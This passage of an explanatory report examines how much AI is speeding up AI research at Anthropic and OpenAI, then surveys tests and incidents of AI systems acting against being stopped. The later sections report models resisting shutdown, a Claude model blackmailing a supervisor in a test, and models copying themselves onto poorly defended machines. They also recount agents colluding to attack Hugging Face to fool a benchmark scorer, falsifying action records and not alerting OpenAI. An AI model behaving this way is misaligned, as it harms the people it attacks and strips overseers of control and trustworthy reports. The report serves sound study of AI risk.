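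METR has since tried a design that doesn't require any participants to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Because the study compares two AI models, it cannot show how much faster either makes people than working without AI. It is also a pilot on one task with an easily measured goal. Still, it suggests that one newer model can make a large difference to real research engineering.

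Scores can also mislead because passing an automatic check is easier than doing acceptable work. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, counts an answer as correct if the code passes the project's tests. METR found that maintainers would not accept many of these passing changes into the official version of the software. Working code can still be hard to read or disrupt other parts of a program. In other work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when reviewers judged the whole result than when a program scored it.

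*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Naam (2026), compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolations and the company data are based on different tasks and methods, so the exact ratios mean little, but the finding that the extrapolated horizons were longer agrees with METR's findings about messy work.

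### Whether tests can give advance warning

If the horizon is now about 40 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 640 hours, or about four months of full-time work, in a little over 14 months, which would be early 2028. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates research projects lasting months by mid-2028. The 2.3-fold error in today's horizon that ErnestScribbler considered would shift the date by only 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months. If real research lagged the test by a factor of 33, as in Naam's comparison, the delay would be about a year and a half, or longer if the gap is growing, as Naam argues.

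It is harder to say how long a time horizon should cause concern. *METR Time Horizons* guesses that a horizon of about six months would probably be enough to double the pace of research inside AI companies. By November 2026 the best public models had reached about a week, and METR already thought AI might have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, as Newsroom America reports. A government using six months as its warning level would still have been waiting for that score, though the doubling might already have happened. The opposite mistake is also possible, since the models in METR's 2025 trial had impressive scores but slowed people down. A government that wants to act on research speed therefore has to measure it directly rather than infer it from time horizons.

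Tests may also underestimate a capable model if it recognizes the test and deliberately underperforms. METR has improved its methods for detecting this, but companies and governments would need those methods most for the models that are best able to evade them.

Even an accurate test comes after training. METR usually needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon, and in May 2026 it had not published one for either GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. A delay of a few weeks may be acceptable if the danger comes from public release, but it may be too long if the company starts using the model for its own research on the first day. The result comes too late in any case for a government that relies on a cap on training.

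METR tries to get around this by assessing models that do not exist yet. Its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, extended past trends to judge whether development over the next six months could make automated research or autonomous replication a serious risk. Six months' notice is useful if progress stays on trend, and company safety policies could build on such forecasts. But the assessment explicitly left out the possibility of a break in the trend, and automated AI research is one of the most likely causes of one.

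## Measurements of how much AI is speeding up research inside companies

If automated research began to change the pace of AI progress, the first signs would be in AI companies' internal records of how staff spend their time, how chips are used and how well unreleased models perform. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published some of this information, and Anthropic let METR examine much more of it. Outsiders can now try to estimate the acceleration factor, which is the current pace of AI progress divided by its pace before AI contributed much to research.

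### What companies could measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, from March 2026, proposes 14 indicators. Some come from experiments, such as tests of AI on research tasks. The rest come from a company's staff and records. They bear on three questions:

| Question | Examples of indicators |
|---|---|
| How much of the research does AI do? | How researchers spend their time; which actions AI may take without approval; the number of researchers; the share of computing that goes to running models internally; computing as a share of research spending |
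| How fast is AI improving? | The yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed score; staff estimates of their own productivity, compared across safety and other teams |
| Can people still supervise the work? | Defects in AI-written work that got past reviewers; attempts by AI to subvert research; the share of staged sabotage that monitors catch; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |

Any one of these indicators can mislead. A company might employ fewer researchers because AI does their work or because the company has run out of money. The paper therefore recommends reading several indicators together. For instance, AI taking a larger part in high-stakes decisions while more of its errors get past reviewers would be more worrying than either change alone. Comparing safety teams with other teams matters because success in safety research is harder to measure, so AI may speed it up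 less. Companies will want to keep some of this information secret, so the paper suggests that governments collect it in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

The first two questions are easy to confuse. AI could do most of a company's work without making its models improve much faster, if the remaining work or the supply of chips limited progress.

### How much of the work AI does

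Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Before Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The increase shows how quickly the engineers changed their habits, but it is a poor measure of how much faster they work, since a block of code might save someone a minute of typing or a week of thought. The share is also no use as a warning from now on because it has little room left to rise.

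Anthropic published a broader measure in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains how the company built the measure. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, chat messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated it, using Epoch AI's scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

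By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervised. AI at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

Part of the sharp rise from 1% to 26% in six months may come from where the threshold for "AI-led" was set. If many tasks were just short of it in February, a modest improvement would have pushed them all over it at once. Having Claude rate Claude also creates an obvious risk of bias. The researcher Benjamin Todd extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. His extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks will be as easy for Claude to take over as the first quarter of them were.

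Choosing what to work on may be the hardest of them. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude is far behind skilled people at setting goals, and it tried to measure one small part of that ability. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the session up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the AI's suggestion or the person's was better. It preferred the AI's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. These results show improvement between models on the same cases, but they do not show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly.

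Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean a system designing and developing its own successor without people, and says it has not reached that point. Its figures cover staff using one model to help build the next. The phrase "AI that builds itself" therefore overstates the evidence, although people could lose control of a very fast process even while they still nominally chose the goals.

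Figures on supervision are more informative about that danger than the share of code. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, AI agents in interactive use were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced. Many instead build tools to keep track of the agents, and human attention has become the limit on output.

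Automated systems now do most of the monitoring. According to IT之家, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and a system that checks actions beforehand blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews finished work, flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, and passes the 50 or so most serious to people, about one in 2,000 of those flagged. People therefore learn of a problem only if the monitors rank it near the top. Most flags may be false alarms, in which case this is a sensible use of reviewers' time.

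### How much faster the staff work

Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of productivity, because a good engineer may improve a program by making it shorter. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Some of the extra work would never have happened without AI. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. No one would have assigned an engineer to it for that long, so it would be wrong to count it as four years saved.

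Anthropic tried to avoid this problem in a poll it ran in March. It asked 130 research employees how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have pursued anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, but finds it plausible that many technical staff do their core work several times faster.

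Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what the claim in its title would literally mean. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between its present situation and one without AI in which every technical employee did four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The article describes a gain of that size as very unlikely. An engineer who now writes code ten times faster but spends most of the day on other things is much less than four times as productive.

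METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, had already found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about risk. It criticized the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. It also cited its own research on how badly people judge AI's effect on their speed. In its 2025 trial, developers thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

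A trial inside a company would be more convincing, but it is probably too late to run a reliable one. In February METR (2026) reported that 30% to 50% of the developers in its later trial were withholding some tasks from it because they did not want to do them without AI. A company whose agents work six times as many hours as its employees has almost nobody working without AI to serve as a comparison.

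Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic's June figures were self-reported and unaudited. The company had a reason to exaggerate them because of its coming share sale, but it also has a reason to report a smaller effect, because it has promised further precautions once AI dramatically accelerates its progress. Outsiders cannot tell which incentive is stronger, so they need someone with no stake in the answer to examine the data.

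### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It is the most thorough outside examination so far of whether AI is speeding up research at a leading developer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

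The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the team's members, but not all, held this view.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

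The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. It allows for errors in each model's score, but not for the choice of models or the way the index turns scores into points. An index needs an assumption about how difficulty is spread across tasks, much as METR's time horizon does. When METR varied such choices, the ratio ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost nothing had changed, to 2.9. According to Brinsa, most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

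METR also repeated the analysis with models from all developers and got 1.4. It offers two explanations for the gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, so a return to normal would look like acceleration. Anthropic's benchmarks are also nearing their maximum scores, which makes recent progress harder to measure.

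Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could still see a single jump at Mythos Preview, with ordinary progress before and after it. Newer, unreleased models stayed on the faster trend, which makes a lasting change more likely, and raised the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to 1.9. A government that followed only public releases would have learned of the change later.

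Faster progress could have causes other than AI. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which covered only Mythos Preview, suggested that Anthropic might have trained the model with an unusually large amount of compute. If so, progress would slow again once training compute returned to its trend. METR, which saw figures that outsiders lacked, is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

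It is much less sure about the rest. METR thinks that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest cause. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level.

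The assessment concerns "well-specified" tasks, where the goal is clear and someone can grade the result. Results on such tasks can fail to carry over to other settings. In Anthropic's experiment on weak-to-strong training, AI agents recovered 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model's full ability, while two human researchers recovered 23%. However, the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size the company sells. METR also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

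The exact number is still uncertain, but it is hard to believe that AI is having no effect, because growth in computing power was the most plausible rival explanation and METR had the data to test it. METR also does not seem to have set out to reach this finding. Mowshowitz writes that its team had not expected much acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

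### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

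These are the data an outsider would most want. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The soundness of that conclusion depends on which bottlenecks METR considered, but readers cannot see the analysis. METR says the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

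There are reasons to trust that judgment. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though companies give it free use of their models, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and it listed what it had to leave out. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the findings and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

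There are also reasons for caution. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and midway through the project it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and other research. METR did not try the unreleased models itself. One member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticizes redactions. It criticized them anyway, but it will face the same pressure in every new assessment.

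A government that wanted to act on the pace of AI research would need the numbers that Anthropic removed, and would have to obtain them by law or in confidence. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early-warning threshold by July. Without the removed numbers, the public is poorly placed to judge whether it had.

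### From twice the pace to ten times the labor

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that doubling the pace of progress implies an enormous effect on the researchers themselves, though it may sound modest for tools that write most of the code. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her argument has four steps.

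Cotra reasons that AI improves both because developers use more computing power in training and because they find better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, better algorithms have to supply the whole acceleration. If each source used to contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the total from two units to four means algorithms must contribute three, so algorithmic progress has to triple. If algorithms used to supply two thirds of the total, algorithmic progress has to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra puts the factor at about 2.5 to 3, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it are uncertain.

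Next, she assumes that algorithmic progress depends equally on researchers' labor and on the computing power available for experiments. In the standard form of this assumption, the rate of progress is proportional to

√(labor × experiment computing)

If AI adds labor but no chips, doubling the rate takes four times the labor and tripling it takes nine times.

The third step allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labor has to keep growing faster than before to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks the necessary gain might be about tenfold after several months, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

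Finally, she compares her result with informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji. On average, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October. She finds that their estimate agrees surprisingly well with hers.

Cotra takes a tenfold gain to mean that each researcher gets ten days to think, read and write for every calendar day. This differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Anthropic probably could not have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

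The conclusion is very sensitive to its inputs. The table below applies her first two steps to METR's range of estimates, without the adjustment for harder ideas. It assumes that computing power and algorithms used to contribute equally. The last column replaces her equal weights with Ho and Whitfill's estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research output.

| Overall pace | Algorithmic progress | Labor needed, equal weights | Labor needed, chips count for two thirds |
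|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 5.8 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times | 22 times |
| 2.9 times | 4.8 times | 23 times | 111 times |

Even with Cotra's own weights, a range of 1.1 to 2.9 in the overall pace becomes a range of 1.4 to 23 in labor. The agreement with the Slack polls is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because some combination of reasonable inputs would match almost any number the staff gave. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

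AI could also help by getting more experiments out of each chip, which the calculation does not count as labor. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small model, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. Well-optimized production code can't be sped up nearly as much as this. But even if AI only doubled the number of experiments Anthropic could run on its chips, the labor needed would fall by half.

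Despite these doubts, the calculation shows that when chips limit research, a small change in the pace of progress can hide a much larger change in how the work gets done. A government that waited for the overall pace to double might find that AI was already doing the equivalent of most of the research labor. Measures of labor, such as how researchers spend their time, should therefore change earlier than an index of finished models.

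METR's finding also bears on whether research labor can substitute for computing power. One of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates suggested that it hardly can, in which case extra labor would have done almost nothing. If AI labor did produce most of a doubling while computing power stayed on its old trend, that estimate is too pessimistic, at least for the amount of labor added so far.

Cotra finds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That outcome depends on whether better models keep adding labor faster than ideas get harder to find. The growth models leave this question open, and a single year of accelerated progress is not enough to settle it.

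### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI released a different kind of measurement. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by how well they predict text. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. His measure applies to the base model, before any post-training. It uses text that the model did not see in training, split into short pieces called tokens:

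L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ)

N is the number of tokens, and p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, given everything before it. L is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which is lower for better models. With natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69.

OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of them. GPT-3.5, from 2022, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. The latest models are below 0.8. OpenAI says that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model with a loss of about 0.76, and it expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

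*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the resources used to train it, would have suggested a slowdown. If the new rate continued, a developer would reduce its loss from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

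This does not mean that OpenAI's progress as a whole is seven times faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. OpenAI's models improved enormously between 2023 and 2025, but mostly through reasoning and training after the initial stage, which the loss does not capture. The later trend looks so steep partly because the earlier one was nearly flat.

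Part of the pattern might also come from the measurement. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, it changed how it splits text into tokens. The new tokens are longer on average, which makes them harder to predict. It is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. If they don't, the change would have hidden some of the earlier improvement and made the later acceleration look sharper. Ord has suggested that the shape of the whole curve may be an artifact, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible. OpenAI admits that its sample of text is small.

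The record also doesn't show why the loss fell faster. OpenAI had reported in July that AI coding took up a rapidly growing share of its research computing, so the company was using far more AI while its loss was falling faster. It may also have been using more chips and better data, or paying more attention to pretraining, the initial stage of training. METR could check the growth of computing power at Anthropic, but the loss figures alone aren't enough to check it at OpenAI. Pachocki is more definite about the future than about the cause, writing that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

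The loss has one practical advantage as a warning sign over the tests and indexes that measure finished models, because developers can watch it fall during training and could stop a run at an agreed level. But companies split text differently and train on different data, so a limit set for one would not mean the same for another unless they agreed on a common test. A given loss also does not correspond to particular abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

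## Tests and incidents in which AI systems act against being stopped

The other candidate for an early point of no return is AI that nobody can stop. Such a system would have to resist being turned off, copy itself to computers outside its developer's control, and keep enough copies running while companies and governments searched for them. Researchers have tested the first two abilities separately, but there is very little evidence about the third.

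### Why a system might resist

A system can't achieve its goal after someone switches it off, so staying on is useful for almost any goal. A capable system might therefore resist shutdown even if nobody had trained it to value its own survival. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that this argument doesn't support fears of catastrophe without further assumptions. A system may also have goals that count against resisting, such as respecting people's wishes. And a catastrophe would ruin many of the things a system might care about, but this gives the system a reason to hold back only if it can tell that its actions are leading to one.

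The best-known test comes from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior. It gave thirteen models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. By Thorstad's account, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Giving the instruction priority over everything else cut Grok 4's rate to 2%.

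Thorstad objects that this test used only one harmless task and that most of the stubborn resistance came from one model. He also describes an experiment in which Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he canceled the shutdown. Both tests show that models can resist being stopped, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use.

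### A wish to survive or a wish to finish

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team ran each version 1,000 times and counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure:

| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| It may get a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
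| Shutdown takes priority over the task, with directions for complying | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace it and its own files will be wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after it has finished the task | 100% |

In the failed runs, Gemini's written reasoning was about finishing the task or saving its work, and often about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The threat of replacement should have provoked a strong drive to survive if Gemini had one. The same clear instructions eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini. A small replication published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, found that o4-mini sabotaged the shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's wording and in none with DeepMind's.

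Palisade also attributes the resistance largely to a drive to complete the task, so the remaining dispute is about how worrying such a drive is. A commenter under DeepMind's article argued that a model that avoids shutdown in order to finish its work is reasoning exactly as the theory predicts. Developers can forbid this behavior but can't list every harmful shortcut in advance. Another commenter replied that protecting one task is different from a general habit of self-preservation, and that the experiment provides no evidence of such a habit.

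The distinction helps predict what a system will do. A model that resists shutdown only to finish its task should stop when someone clearly cancels the task, and in these tests nearly all the models did. But companies now give agents projects that last for days, and an agent trying to finish such a project could resist being stopped for just as long.

### Requests that a model can check

Real agents have good reason to ignore some requests to stop, because an attacker could have written them. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) therefore gave models a way to check whether a request came from a trusted operator. They inserted six kinds of shutdown request at ten points in each of 150 recorded agent tasks or sessions, and tested seven models, for a total of 63,000 trials.

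The models failed to comply in about 2% of cases. The table shows the results for command-line tasks and for two smaller experiments in which models had no way to check a request. In the last experiment, researchers hid a fake request in data that the agent read, so the correct response was to continue the task.

| Model | Did not stop, could check | Did not stop, could not check | Obeyed a fake request |
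|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5's 23%, which would look alarming by itself, probably reflects caution rather than resistance, because the model also ignored nearly all the fake requests and always stopped on these tasks when it could check whether a request was real. Gemini was too compliant and stopped for almost anyone.

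In recordings of real developers' sessions, about 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, so caution does not explain every failure. The reason models gave most often there was that the task came first. On the benchmark tasks, models sometimes tried to finish nearly completed work before stopping. Kimi K3, for example, confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then asked to postpone it because it had not yet submitted a finished fix. In most failures on these tasks, the model issued its next command without refusing, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would miss them.

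These failures are mild compared with sabotage or blackmail. The researchers did not run the models' commands on the benchmark tasks, so the results show whether a model would carry on, but not how far it would go to avoid being stopped.

### Copying itself to other computers

A developer who can turn off the server can still stop a model that ignores a request to stop, unless the model is also running somewhere else. RepliBench, a 2025 test from the UK's AISI, covers four groups of skills a model would need to get itself running elsewhere: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, setting them up on new computers and staying there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of RepliBench's 20 kinds of task. But RepliBench scored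 the skills separately, and a model that has most of them may still fail to combine them.

Air and colleagues at Palisade tested the whole process by telling agents to break into a computer and set up a working copy of a model there. Among Anthropic's models, the success rate rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6, released nine months later. OpenAI's rose from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4. These models had no access to their own weights, so they copied an open-weight model instead. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model small enough to run on a single data-center chip, copied itself in 33% of attempts. In a longer demonstration, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

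The rates leave out runs in which the model refused, and GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time. The targets were also deliberately easy. Each had a known type of weakness, no further defenses and hardware that could run the model. The experiment shows that current models can copy themselves when someone tells them to and nobody is defending the target.

There is less evidence that models copy themselves without being told to. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested 21 models, and in one setting agents had to balance a changing workload. Two large open models started copies of themselves in 80% and 100% of runs, and tried to go beyond three copies in 40% and 100%. Smaller models from the same families started none. Running more copies is a normal way to handle a heavy workload, so this is better evidence of poor judgment about limits than of a desire to escape.

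### Surviving a determined response

Self-copying systems spread only if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before somebody removes it. In Palisade's experiments, a larger Qwen model succeeded in 6% of attempts on the third machine in a chain. At that rate, a copy would need about 17 attempts to make one new copy, compared with three at a 33% success rate. Defenders could keep the average below one by securing likely targets or finding copies faster. Nobody has measured these rates against defenders who are trying to do either.

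Hardware requirements currently help defenders. Even the small Qwen model ran on a chip that few ordinary computers have, and the best open models need several such chips. An owner may notice that someone else is using these expensive chips. A weaker model could hide on more machines, but would be less able to evade the people looking for it.

Once a copy is running, however, it no longer depends on the computer it came from, so shutting down the original server would not stop it. Disconnecting a network would stop the copies on it from spreading but not from running. Defenders would have to find every copy, because any they missed could start replicating again. Barnett therefore rates the release of a model that can run itself as almost impossible to undo. His rating assumes that such a model is good enough at surviving, which no test has shown. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic and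 OpenAI have both given autonomous replication less weight in later versions of their safety policies.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents took serious unauthorized actions outside their test environment. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with the ExploitGym benchmark, using tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave each other messages on an internal system.

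*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research scientist investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

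The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers and could have had perfect scores without attacking anyone, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the answers. Many recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, but joined because other agents were doing it. A few refused. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' actions. All the examples the investigators found were small tests, and the reasoning they read was about deceiving the scorer, not people.

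Some of the agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own runs, because the results might help the others. Agents acting as recruiters pressured those with little time left. This is evidence against an individual survival drive, but a group that can spare its members may be harder to stop than a single agent that protects itself.

In this case, the agents were easy to stop once it happened. Early on July 12, many of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think an outside process ended their runs, apparently not in response to the attack. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13, and some of those agents just waited or told the others that they had lost access. Other agents then broke further into OpenAI's systems and gained full control of a research cluster. On July 19, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate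 and begin stopping the runs. It later quarantined the research model's weights. In its account, OpenAI does not mention any agent copying its own weights elsewhere.

Detection was much slower. One OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board in late May, about eight weeks before the company began stopping the runs, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand how significant it was. OpenAI had not applied its usual monitoring to these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. It now expects staff to pause an activity after the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

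The independent investigators had only six days on site and did not cover the later break-in at OpenAI. They could not query the research model, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack. Cotra, writing for herself in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get.

GPT-5.6 Sol also obeyed nearly every genuine shutdown request in the tests by Biyani and colleagues. A model can therefore obey shutdown requests and still do serious harm, because nobody sends one until they know something is wrong.

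### Similar disclosures

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, according to *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026). The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. They treated the real systems as part of the exercise, so the incidents were largely a human mistake.

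The UK institute's case is harder to excuse in that way. AISI found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking challenge. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of the actions to Claude Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes that its models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking in both cases. The rates are therefore weak evidence about the products that customers use, but companies also run models with reduced safeguards internally, where they first use their most capable systems.

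### Which line is closer

Current AI systems still appear to be well short of unstoppable. Most stop when they get a clear request that they can verify, they have copied themselves only to poorly defended machines, and people ended each of these incidents once they noticed it. The point of no return for automated AI research looks closer. METR thinks that Anthropic's pace of improvement has already about doubled, and Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from newer systems are probably approaching the level needed for an intelligence explosion.

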